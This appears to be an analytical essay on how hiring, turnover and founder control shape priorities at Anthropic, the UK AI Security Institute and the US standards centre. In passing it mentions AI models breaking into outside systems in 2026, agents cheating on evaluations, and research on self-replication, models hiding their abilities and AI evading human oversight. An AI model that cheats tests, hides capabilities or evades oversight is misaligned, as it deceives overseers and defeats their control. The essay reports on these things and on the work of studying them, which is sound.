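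Most of the founders were machine-learning researchers, as were most of the colleagues they left behind, so profession does not explain the split. Several had worked on GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, and Kaplan and McCandlish had led research on how predictably models improve as they get larger. They had no objection to building powerful AI. The attraction-selection-attrition (ASA) model would therefore predict that Anthropic kept its founders' beliefs that AI could be catastrophic and that careful people should be among the first to build it.

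### Later moves and retention

Jan Leike, the former co-leader of Superalignment, and John Schulman moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024. Schulman wanted to concentrate on alignment but denied that OpenAI had failed to support such research. He left Anthropic after about six months. In January 2026 Andrea Vallone, who had led OpenAI's research on how ChatGPT should respond to distressed users, joined Leike's team. In July, Chang (2026) mentioned several former OpenAI staff who had gone to Anthropic in *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO*. At least one person, Dylan Scandinaro, went the other way, leaving Anthropic to run OpenAI's Preparedness team.

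The most widely quoted retention figures come from a 2025 report by SignalFire, a venture-capital firm that tracks careers through online profiles and other public data. Among people hired at least two years earlier, it found that 80 per cent had stayed for two years at Anthropic, 78 per cent at Google DeepMind, 67 per cent at OpenAI and 64 per cent at Meta. These rates are equivalent to annual losses of about 11 per cent at Anthropic and 18 per cent at OpenAI. SignalFire also estimated that engineers at OpenAI were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as engineers at Anthropic were to leave for OpenAI.

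These figures cover all staff, so they are weak evidence about safety researchers in particular. Anthropic was also small in early 2023, so its 80 per cent figure is probably based on fewer than 200 people, too few to distinguish it from DeepMind's. A fast-growing company whose shares are rising in value will keep most of its staff and hire from larger rivals, whatever anyone thinks about risk. The net movement towards Anthropic is probably real, but the figures can't show how much of it was due to concerns about safety.

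### Growth to 5,300 employees

Pasricha, in *Pro Weekly*, reported that Anthropic grew from 85 to 300 employees in 2023. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) gives later figures from the company's filing. The last column of the table shows the largest possible share of staff who were already there at the previous date, which assumes that nobody left.

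| Date | Employees | Largest possible share from the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2023 | 85 | |
| Late 2023 | 300 | 28% |
| End of 2024 | 940 | 32% |
| 30 September 2026 | 5,300 | 18% |

At least 82 per cent of the staff in September 2026 had therefore joined in the previous 21 months. As in the worked example of a growing team, recruitment affects this share much more than departures do. At SignalFire's retention rate for Anthropic, about 770 of the 940 earlier staff would have remained, making up 15 per cent of the workforce. At its rate for OpenAI, they would have made up 12 per cent.

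There is no reliable public count of how many of the 5,300 staff work on safety. Any count would depend on whether it included engineers who block misuse or protect the models from theft, as well as alignment researchers. The number of safety staff could also grow while their share of the company fell. If 100 people had worked on safety at the end of 2024 and 400 did now, their share would have fallen from 11 to 8 per cent.

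Founders can keep control of priorities through such growth if they and people who agree with them hold the senior posts. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity in September 2026 that at AI companies "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" about extinction (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Growth could produce this pattern if early recruits were more worried than later ones and have since been promoted. But senior staff may also be more concerned because they know more about what the newest models can do.

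Anthropic's founders also have formal control. Under the arrangements described in its S-1 filing, a company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, generally chooses a majority of the directors. Other employees receive a special class of share that carries votes on a few matters. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and that the Trust will run the company once enough founders have left. If so, recruitment at Anthropic also affects who holds votes.

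### The resignations of 2026

Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team, resigned in February 2026. In a public letter, Sharma warned that the world was in peril from AI and other crises, and described how hard it was to let values govern actions, including at Anthropic. The letter was too general to show which company decisions, if any, Sharma objected to.

Jacob Coxon's resignation in September drew far more attention. He had researched AI training for about three years, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) reports that he worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, so his departure did not shrink a safety team. His main concern was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. Coxon wrote that neither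 company was acting responsibly. He said OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's understand the danger but are "locked in a race to get there first".

Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He still has shares in OpenAI. Giving up money makes his concern more credible, but he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, only that he expected pressure to race would eventually make it cut corners. His resignation therefore reflects a prediction about Anthropic's operative goals by someone who worked there briefly, and is weak evidence that those goals had already changed.

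The most informative replies came from colleagues who stayed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, also reports that Hubinger admitted the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Marks wrote that researchers only have methods that "nudge" models towards better behaviour, and that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals.

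Coxon, Hubinger and Marks seem to agree about the danger and disagree about whether working at a frontier developer reduces it, so Coxon's departure doesn't show that the people who remain are less worried. In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), RogerDearnaley gives the case for staying in the race. If the chance of things going well is 80 per cent when Anthropic moves quickly and 60 per cent when someone else does, stopping alone is a bad bet, even for someone who thinks a 20 per cent risk of disaster is appalling.

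That calculation leaves out any effect Anthropic has on the race. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's racing induces others to race, which could lower both percentages. People convinced by this objection have a reason to leave Anthropic or never apply, while those who accept the bet have a reason to stay. Attrition could then leave the staff just as frightened of AI but more united in believing that Anthropic should build it. A survey of how seriously employees take extinction would not detect that change.

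Other departures may be unrelated to this. One former Anthropic researcher briefly held a US government appointment, and many employees leave without saying why. It is no easier to tell why employees stay. They may agree with the company, hope to change it from inside or be waiting for shares to vest.

### What the flotation could change

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company's roughly 5,300 employees have combined holdings of $232 billion, according to *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026). The average is about $44 million each, although holdings must vary greatly between early and recent recruits.

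Sudden wealth could affect priorities in several ways, though no one has had time to measure them yet. Palazzolo, in *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*, raises the possibility that people will leave. The longest-serving employees probably hold the most shares, so an exodus would remove many of those who knew the company when it was small. Employees with unvested shares have a reason to stay, and perhaps to avoid supporting a launch delay that might lower the share price. But employees who no longer need a salary can object to a launch without fearing dismissal.

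Earlier share sales make the flotation's effects harder to isolate. Sacra, an investment research site, reports that in February 2026 Anthropic let current and former employees sell $5–6 billion of shares, so some were already rich enough to leave. The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* described plans for unusually long lock-ups, periods in which shareholders may not sell. If people leave when a lock-up ends, money will be a likely reason for the timing, even if they also dislike the company's direction.

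The prospect of an IPO may also have changed who applied. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) contrasts effective altruists with "IPO hopefuls" and describes a bitter split between Anthropic and the safety movement that helped create it. Someone who joined in 2021 was taking a chance on a new company with an unusual mission, whereas by 2026 a recruit could want the same job for the pay alone. This change affects the attraction step of ASA, and it would make the founders' outlook less common among staff even if the company interviewed people exactly as before.

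### Four versions of a safety policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company intends to have in place as its models become more dangerous. It is the counterpart of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The table lists the changes most relevant here.

| Version | Main change |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Set safety levels, modelled on those for biological laboratories, and promised to pause training if safeguards fell behind capabilities |
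| October 2024 | Defined two main capability thresholds: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and automation of AI research |
| May 2025 | Excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that one level of security had to withstand |
| February 2026 | Dropped the promise to pause regardless of what rivals did, and added a safety roadmap and regular risk reports |

The original promise to pause could have stopped the company's most valuable work. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* described the promise's removal as the loss of "a core safety commitment". Critics could reasonably add that a promise to pause is worth little if a company withdraws it as it gets closer to building dangerous models. Kaplan told TIME that Anthropic would help nobody by stopping training while competitors went ahead. According to TIME, the new policy still provided for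 a delay if Anthropic led the race and its leaders thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

Turnover among leaders cannot explain the change, since the Amodeis and Kaplan were in charge when Anthropic made the promise and when it withdrew it. New staff may have pressed for more freedom, but there is no public evidence that they did. Money and competition are more plausible causes. Anthropic raised $30 billion from investors the same month, according to Sacra. But the founders' convictions may be enough to explain the change. In 2023 they could promise caution and still expect to stay at the front of AI development. When those two aims seemed to conflict, they gave up the promise. ASA's prediction that founders' views persist is compatible with a large policy change if the founders held two views that later conflicted.

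### The delay of November 2026

Eleven days after the flotation, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In an essay that StanislavKrym quotes, he wrote that the company had decided to require better alignment and security than it then had. The main aims were to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. He said no incident had prompted the delay.

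Lotz (2026) reports a second measure in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. After training each model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it to research how to make later models more capable. Amodei presents this as a small first step towards a speed limit on self-improvement, but still considers a complete halt "infeasible and undesirable".

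Some readers doubted that the delay was costly. One commenter, Archimedes, suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the six weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that a sham pause would be so egregious that an employee would expose it. That is a fair point, but an employee who believed in the company's strategy might be slow to do so. Anthropic's computing contracts make any idle time expensive. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports commitments of $637 billion, including minimum payments that the company owes however little capacity it uses. But chips not pretraining a model can serve customers or run experiments, so the delay could have cost much less than six weeks of computing.

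The delay is still better evidence of priorities than a written policy, because it changed what the company did. It also went further than Mowshowitz had expected from the October filing, which he took to mean that Anthropic would slow down only along with the rest of the industry. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Amodei described an earlier delay, before the rapid growth, when the company held back the first version of Claude, its AI model, for about six months. Anthropic therefore seems to have remained willing to accept some delay as it grew to 5,300 people, which is what one would expect if the same founders made both decisions.

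Staff may have influenced the November decision without anyone joining or leaving. In July more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers, including senior researchers at Anthropic, signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development. In September Coxon resigned and Amodei published his first essay in favour of slowing down. Pressure from employees could explain this order of events, but the summer's hacking incidents and the growing demand for regulation could explain it equally well.

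RogerDearnaley notes that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities work to alignment and safety. The company's leaders already wanted more caution, so in this case the change in priorities led to the change in staffing. The transferred researchers could still influence the safety work, since they will bring habits they formed while making models more powerful.

### Whether the two companies grew apart

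The movement of staff between OpenAI and Anthropic seems to have changed what employees believe more than what the companies do. Coxon, who had worked at both, saw a clear difference in how seriously staff took the danger, though he is only one witness and spent just four months at one of the companies. But he thought both were behaving irresponsibly, and their decisions have been similar in several ways. Both set thresholds for biological weapons and for AI that improves itself, and both paused some training after their models broke into outside systems in 2026. OpenAI slowed one model in August and shelved another in September, and Anthropic delayed its next one in November.

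This similarity could arise even if the staffs differ, because the companies compete for the same customers, face the same laws and learned of the same kinds of incident within weeks of each other. The comparison therefore gives some support to the view that outside pressures matter more than staffing.

But Anthropic may also have made OpenAI more cautious than it would otherwise have been. Amodei says many recruits chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He claims that almost every time a few have done so, those companies have become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz warns that candidates may name whatever they think will show they fit in, which would give rivals a false idea of what recruits want. If Amodei is even partly right, the founders' departure first separated people with different priorities,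 and competition for recruits then made the two companies' practices more alike.

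## The UK AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute competes with OpenAI and Anthropic for some of the same researchers, but it is part of the British government. Since 2023, ministers have changed its name, its remit and the department it sits in. The institute also hires many of its researchers for only a year or two, so in principle its staff could change almost as quickly as the instructions it receives from ministers.

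### From taskforce to Cabinet Office

The institute began in 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce and became the AI Safety Institute that November, at the AI summit at Bletchley Park. It was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In January 2024 the institute was still advertising for people to build and lead some of its research teams. Ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the department released a research agenda under the new name on 6 May, according to techUK's *The UK’s AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025).

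The institute had around 250 staff by spring 2026, according to its job advertisement *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations*, published under its old name, the AI Safety Institute. DSIT's annual report (2026) put the number of technical staff at over 100, or roughly two in five. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave the same number in October in his speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026). The technical side may have stopped growing, or officials may be repeating a round number. In November the AI Security Institute's *Careers* page listed no technical vacancies.

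In July 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the science department. Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026) describes where its main parts went. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) adds that the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, along with responsibility for AI strategy and for getting the civil service to use AI. Online safety and disinformation went to the culture department. The institute is therefore now further from some of the government's work on societal harms and closer to officials whose job is to promote AI.

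### Hiring outside open competition

Departments normally have to fill civil service posts through fair and open competition. In 2024 the institute told the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service recruitment, that this didn't suit the people it wanted, who were used to starting a job about a week after applying. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes what followed.

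The law lets the Commission exempt appointments from open competition when the needs of the Civil Service justify it. The science department argued that the institute had to grow quickly and needed skills that government lacked. The Commission then piloted "class approvals", which let the institute make a small number of exempt appointments within agreed limits. These limits covered the type of role and the recruitment process, which had to include technical and behavioural interviews. The institute reported regularly on how it used the approvals. The Commission later raised the department's allowance and extended the approach to other organisations.

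An exemption makes it easier to hire people whom existing staff already know, but exempt posts can still be advertised publicly. In 2024 the AI Safety Institute publicly advertised a technical post under the label "Temporary (not fair and open)". The post lasted 12 to 24 months and was open to people on loan from elsewhere in government or on secondment from an outside employer.

That post paid between £85,000 and £135,000. About half was ordinary civil service salary and the rest was an allowance for technical skills, which let the institute pay far more than the normal rate for the grade. The government's pension contribution, currently 28.97 per cent, applies only to the salary, so it adds about 15 per cent to the full package. The AI Security Institute's April 2026 advertisement, *Research Scientist, AISI*, gives the same range, so inflation had probably reduced the pay's real value by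 then.

The institute's talent team also approaches researchers at frontier developers and engineers at start-ups, and the team's manager oversees the institute's presence "at conferences and in the AI safety community". People from that community are likely to know the arguments about loss of control already, even if they have never worked for government.

Security vetting also limits whom the institute can hire. Some posts need no vetting, but the common vetting levels usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest usually requires ten. The institute can sponsor visas for technical staff of almost any nationality, while other staff must meet the civil service's nationality rules.

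The institute advertised for someone to cover the post in charge of talent and operations, but would consider only people who already held security clearance. That favours candidates from government, defence and their contractors. Adam Beaumont, who had come from the intelligence agency GCHQ, chaired the selection panel. The requirement limited who could oversee recruitment, though it may only have been a way to fill a temporary post quickly.

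### What fixed terms imply for turnover

Fixed terms can produce high turnover even when everyone is content. Suppose a team stays the same size, its members' start dates are evenly spread and nobody leaves before the end of a term. If terms last T months and a share s of people stay for another term of the same length, the proportion who leave each year is

annual loss = (12 ÷ T) × (1 − s)

| Share who stay on when a term ends | 12-month terms | 18-month terms | 24-month terms |
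|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 67% | 50% |
| Half | 50% | 33% | 25% |
| 80% | 20% | 13% | 10% |
| 90% | 10% | 7% | 5% |

According to DSIT, 7.1 per cent of civil servants left government employment in 2024–25. With staff on two-year terms, the institute would have to keep 86 per cent of those whose terms ended to match that rate, or 64 per cent to match the roughly 18 per cent annual loss that SignalFire's figures imply for OpenAI.

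The institute's overall turnover also depends on how many people have fixed terms. If 100 technical staff had two-year terms and half of them stayed on, 25 would leave each year. If the other 150 staff left at the average civil service rate, about 11 more would go. The institute would then lose about 14 per cent of its staff a year, twice the civil service average. Rapid growth would lower the rate for a while, because recent recruits would not yet have reached the end of a term.

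The department's turnover figures are a poor guide to turnover at the institute. In 2025–26, 12.8 per cent of the department's core staff left, about half of them for other parts of government, and 6.3 per cent left the civil service altogether. The institute's 250 people made up about 7 per cent of the core staff, so a quarter of them could have left in a year and added less than two percentage points to the department's rate. Secondees on their own employers' payrolls may not be counted in these figures.

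Institute managers seem to want people to stay longer. Tech Nation's *Cyber Security researcher* describes a post at the institute for people who can commit to at least 24 months. That is a sensible minimum for work in which a researcher must learn how a model behaves, build tests and run them on several of its successors.

Fixed terms affect priorities mainly by giving managers frequent choices about whom to employ. With two-year terms, about half the posts come up for renewal or replacement each year. A director who wanted more security engineers and fewer alignment researchers could change most of the team within two years without dismissing anyone. Outsiders would find this hard to see, because each departure would look like the ordinary end of a contract.

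Short terms also make people think about their next job, as central bankers and securities lawyers do. Tomek Korbak, for example, went from the institute to OpenAI. Civil servants may need approval for new jobs for up to a year after they leave, or two years if they were senior. Across the whole department, officials approved all 33 applications in 2025–26 and attached conditions to 12.

### Leaders and their professions

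The institute's research leaders came mainly from AI companies and universities. The table draws on the institute's *About* page and announcements of later appointments.

| Leader | Role | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Ian Hogarth | Chair | Technology investor and entrepreneur |
| Jade Leung | Chief technology officer until September 2026, then vice-chair | Led the governance team at OpenAI |
| Geoffrey Irving | Chief scientist; had left the post by November 2026 | Led research at OpenAI and Google DeepMind |
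| Adam Beaumont | Interim director until August 2026 | Chief AI officer at GCHQ |
| Henry de Zoete | Director from August 2026 | Start-up founder and government adviser on AI |

Ministers renamed the institute in February 2025, before Beaumont, a former GCHQ official, took charge of it. In *Our 2025 year in review*, published that December, Beaumont (2025) wrote of having joined "only a few months ago". The appointment therefore doesn't explain the shift towards security. The government may have chosen someone from GCHQ because it had already decided to emphasise security, as some governments choose former bankers to run central banks because they want low inflation.

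Beaumont's intelligence background, which would suggest a focus on misuse, is also a poor guide to what the institute did that year. Beaumont praised the "more focused remit", but the achievements listed in the review include several on loss of control, among them a test for early signs that AI systems can copy themselves. British intelligence officials may see loss of control as part of their own subject. Westminster Brief records a House of Lords debate in which a peer quoted the head of MI5, the domestic security service, on AI systems that might "evade human oversight and control".

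After about a year, Beaumont returned to GCHQ. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* reports that de Zoete, the new director, had played a key role in setting up the institute. Nate Burnikell, who had spent a decade in government departments, became chief strategy officer. Neither came from a security agency, so if ministers had wanted security professionals to run the institute, they did not keep to that for long.

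More of the technical leadership left in the following weeks. Leung gave up her full-time posts as chief technology officer and prime minister's adviser at the end of September for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She stayed on as vice-chair and became security adviser to a new AI taskforce at the centre of government. By November the institute described Irving as its former chief scientist. Leung had helped build the institute's research programme. These departures could take a year or more to affect its publications.

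### Work before and after the renaming

The minister's explanation for the new name left the institute a lot of discretion. *Letter AI Security Institute*, sent in 2025, said that the institute would study "the most serious risks" and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, because other programmes in the department dealt with them. One such programme, the Fairness Innovation Challenge, paid for ways to reduce discrimination by AI. The letter also noted that AI capabilities relevant to national security were improving rapidly. It did not tell the institute to stop work on alignment, so someone who considered loss of control the most serious risk could continue that work.

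There are signs that the institute did this work both before and after it was renamed. In January 2024 it sought a "Loss of Control Evaluations Lead" to study whether AI systems could copy themselves and spread, or improve themselves without human control. It also sought someone to lead a team on safeguards, the measures that stop people misusing a model. The self-replication test that Beaumont described almost two years later continued the work on loss of control.

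The table counts work the institute chose to mention after it was renamed. The first column covers seven example research areas on its website in June 2026, and the second covers 11 specific projects in Beaumont's review that fit one of the three kinds of risk.

| Risk | Research areas, June 2026 | Projects in the 2025 review |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse and attacks on AI systems | 2: cyber misuse, safeguards | 4: biosecurity tests with OpenAI and Anthropic, tampering with training data, attacks on AI agents, a cyber testing tool |
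| Loss of control | 3: alignment, control, autonomy | 4: self-replication, models that hide their abilities, a tool for research on controlling AI, monitoring models' reasoning |
| Societal harms | 2: human influence, societal resilience | 3: persuasion, emotional relationships with AI, effects on the economy |

Loss of control has at least as many entries as misuse in both columns, which is evidence against the idea that the institute became a narrow security agency. But the table counts a small experiment the same as a large programme. Persuasion could also count as misuse, and because some misuse work is secret, misuse probably takes up more staff time than its share of the table suggests.

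Publications can also lag behind a change of priorities. The persuasion study had over 76,000 participants and appeared in the journal *Science* in late 2025, so researchers may well have begun it before the renaming. Plans and vacancies are better evidence of what the institute wanted to do next. In November 2025 it agreed a partnership with Google DeepMind that covers people's emotional relationships with AI, AI's effects on economic activity, and ways to monitor models' reasoning. The institute also helps mobilise more than £15 million in grants for research by others, a large sum compared with its annual budget of £66 million, though the grants may run for several years.

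After the renaming, the AI Security Institute advertised jobs covering a range of risks. In October 2025 it sought a specialist in chemical and biological risk (*Research Scientist*) and someone to help government prepare for AI that transforms society (*Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*). For a 2026 post on risks from AI agents, it would accept experience of analysing threats in AI safety, cybersecurity, national security or another field, so it had chosen the subject before it knew the recruit's profession.

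The advertisements suggest that some of the change was only in the name. In 2024 the institute introduced itself as the first state-backed organisation focused on "advanced AI safety for the public interest". In April 2026 it used almost the same sentence, with "advancing AI security" in place of the earlier phrase. It listed the risks it dealt with as cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, large-scale societal disruption and loss of control. The 2026 advertisement also describes what the institute had built "in just one year", although the institute was by then well over two years old and had probably reused an older text.

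The one clear change is that ministers excluded bias and free speech from the institute's work. Neither appears among the research areas or in Beaumont's review, although the institute still studies other societal harms. It is less certain how much work the order ended. If the institute had done little on bias before 2025, the order mostly ruled out work it might have done later.

Alignment research may have survived because the people who cared about it stayed. Leung and Irving held senior technical posts after the renaming, and the talent team was still recruiting from the AI safety community. A letter asking for work on "the most serious risks" leaves staff to decide which risks those are. If nearly all the institute's researchers had been security engineers, the same instruction might have produced a different programme.

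Ministers may also have wanted the research to continue. Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) reproduces a written answer in which a minister listed "risks from autonomous systems" alongside cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and crime. If that was the government's view from the start, the staff did not have to protect the work. But the institute's own warnings may have helped to form that view. In the Lords debate, the same peer quoted the institute's warning of a possible "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control", so its researchers were influencing what politicians counted as a security risk.

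The renaming is therefore only a weak test of the staffing hypothesis, because the new orders did not conflict with what the research staff wanted to do. The departures of 2026 may be a better test. If the institute does much less alignment research in 2027 without being told to cut it, the loss of its chief technology officer and chief scientist will be a plausible cause. The move to the Cabinet Office will make the cause harder to identify, because new managers arrived in the same few months.

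Foreign governments and companies can also change the institute's work. In September 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that the institute regained access after 17 days. A longer interruption would have prevented it from testing models before their release, whoever it employed. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute should rely less on such tests, for example by helping British companies that check AI systems for others, or by developing ways to verify what AI developers are doing. Ministers would need to widen its remit for it to help those companies, and the verification work would probably need specialists that it does not have in large numbers.

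### The Alan Turing Institute's turn to defence

In July 2025 the science secretary, Peter Kyle, asked for a much larger change at the Alan Turing Institute, an independent charity and Britain's national institute for data science and AI. Its three priorities had been environmental sustainability, health, and defence and national security. Kyle wrote to the chair of its trustees proposing a shift towards national security, defence and "sovereign capability", meaning technology that Britain controls itself. Parallel Parliament's *Alan Turing Institute* (2025) reproduces a minister's answer describing the letter.

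The answer calls this a proposal, whereas Times Higher Education's *UK's AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* reports that Kyle directed the change. The Turing depended heavily on government money, so the difference matters less than it would for a charity with other income. The Turing's chief executive, Jean Innes, resigned some weeks later.

The order of events suggests that political direction changed both the leadership and the work, but the Turing was already in turmoil. The institute's chief technology officer left in May, two months before the letter, according to DIGIT. Helen Margetts and Cosmina Dorobantu, who jointly directed its public policy programme, left in July. These departures were so close to the letter that it is hard to tell whether people resigned because of it, had anticipated it or were leaving anyway. In September a member of the House of Lords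 asked whether the programme would close now that both directors had gone, according to Parallel Parliament. If it did close, their departure and the new priorities would both be possible causes.

Many staff were unhappy for reasons other than defence. The institute had been cutting jobs and projects, and employees said in a letter that managers had not acted on their complaints. One employee told Times Higher Education that Innes's resignation "alone won't fix the Turing" and that the rest of the leadership should go too. A new chief executive might therefore have arrived and changed the institute's priorities even if Kyle had never written.

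Recruitment then followed the new direction. In June 2026 the Alan Turing Institute was advertising fixed-term research posts in defence and national security, including work on protecting satellite networks from cyberattack. One two-year post, paying about £45,500 to £51,500, required eligibility for Developed Vetting, a clearance that usually requires ten years of residence in Britain. Many academics who came from abroad to study health or climate data would not qualify. Each such post makes it a little harder for the Alan Turing Institute to return to its earlier subjects, because the new staff will have come for defence work and will know that field best.

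## The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The United States founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the same month as Britain. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department laboratory. In June 2025, four months after Britain renamed its institute, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By November 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because President Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". Between April and July 2026 the government chose three different people to lead it. If new leaders bring new priorities, its work should have changed noticeably that year.

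### NIST's measurement culture

NIST mostly measures things and helps others measure them. It calibrates instruments, accredits laboratories and sells reference materials, which are samples of known composition that laboratories can use to check their equipment. Its scientists want to know whether a test measures what it is supposed to, and whether another laboratory would get the same result.

The centre treats AI models in the same way. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on draft guidance meant to make tests of language models more valid, transparent and reproducible. The centre also reports its own results with margins of error. A chart that NIST (2026) released in July compares American and Chinese models on a scale where every 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model has an even chance of solving a task,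 a model 200 points ahead would solve it about 76 per cent of the time, and a model 400 points ahead about 91 per cent.

If an AI agent cheats on a test, a measurement scientist may see a score that overstates the agent's ability, while an alignment researcher may see an agent doing something its developers did not intend. The centre's research blog has an article on cheating, which opens by explaining that evaluations exist to compare how models perform.

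This culture has probably helped the centre survive a change of government, since politicians of either party can support accurate tests. Chris Fall, a director appointed by the Trump administration, called "independent, rigorous measurement science" essential to understanding AI. This culture also leads the centre to favour risks that someone can already measure.

### The dispute over Paul Christiano

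In March 2024 the news site VentureBeat, citing unnamed sources, reported that some NIST staff had threatened to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano. Christiano had led alignment research at OpenAI before founding the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. According to the report, the staff feared that his links with effective altruism and longtermism would damage NIST's objectivity. The Department of Commerce made him the institute's head of AI safety the following month.

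The dispute was about which backgrounds were acceptable for staff at a measurement laboratory. Few people had thought longer than Christiano about how AI systems might escape human control, and someone who took that danger seriously would see this as his main qualification. But NIST's influence depends on companies trusting its measurements, so a scientist there could reasonably worry about a colleague who already had strong views on what the tests would find. In ASA terms, existing staff tried to keep out someone who did not fit, and the department overruled them. The report does not establish how many people objected.

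The institute's early publications did not closely reflect Christiano's background. Its first draft guideline was about managing misuse risk. The trade association SIIA (2024) commented on it in September 2024, and the institute published a second draft a few months later. The department had asked Christiano to focus on capabilities that threaten national security, so his instructions may have influenced the guideline more than his own ranking of the risks did.

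### The directors

| Director | Time in post | Background | Departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | February 2024 to February 2025 | White House economic adviser | Left 16 days after President Trump took office |
| Collin Burns | About four days in April 2026, or never formally in post | Researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic | White House removed him because of his work for Anthropic, according to unnamed sources |
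| Chris Fall | April to July 2026 | Science official at the Department of Energy | Resigned; an unnamed official said the appointment was always temporary |
| Arvind Raman (acting) | Since July 2026 | Dean of engineering at Purdue University, then director of NIST | Still acting director in early November |

Kelly negotiated the first agreements that let the institute test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that her departure left the institute's direction under the new president uncertain. Fourteen months passed between her departure and Burns's selection. Andrew Kane, the centre's chief of staff, introduces it in a March presentation (NIST, 2026).

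Accounts differ on how Burns was removed. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), the administration reportedly pushed him out after four days in the job. The trade site MeriTalk cites a Washington Post report that this happened after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. But according to Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026), the Department of Commerce chose Fall while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining. An official thanked Burns and said the department had decided to go in a different direction.

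The Post's explanation is plausible because Anthropic was in a dispute with the government. The company had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, and Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, had declared Anthropic a risk to national security.

If the unnamed sources are right, the White House rejected Burns because he had worked at Anthropic. His views on AI risk do not seem to have been the reason. He should have fitted in well with the centre's existing staff, since he was lead author on OpenAI's paper on weak-to-strong generalisation and Christiano had also worked on alignment at OpenAI. One case does not establish a general rule against hiring Anthropic's former staff, but such a rule would affect which views the centre could recruit, because many of the researchers most concerned about loss of control have worked at Anthropic.

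Fall had spent most of his career managing government science. According to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026), he had held senior posts at the Office of Naval Research, directed the Department of Energy's Office of Science and spent three years at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government. When he resigned, an unnamed Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary, but the department's April statement, as Mitchell quotes it, had simply called him "the next Director". The department expected to announce a successor within weeks, but by early November it had not found a permanent one.

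### Staff and money

The centre is small. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in July 2026 that the British institute had more than three times as many staff. It had around 250, so the centre probably had about 80 at most.

Estimates of the center's budget differ because some leave out a loan. Congress gave it $10 million for 2026, and it also had a $10 million loan from a government technology fund to spend over two years. Together, that makes about $15 million for the year. The think tank IFP estimates that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 43 people and leave nothing for computing.

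IFP's estimate assumes a salary of $195,200, the top of the standard federal pay scale in Washington. IFP says senior researchers would need more, which the centre can offer only through special pay arrangements. The centre can also bring in guest researchers, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. The centre has so few staff that losing a handful of specialists could end a line of work.

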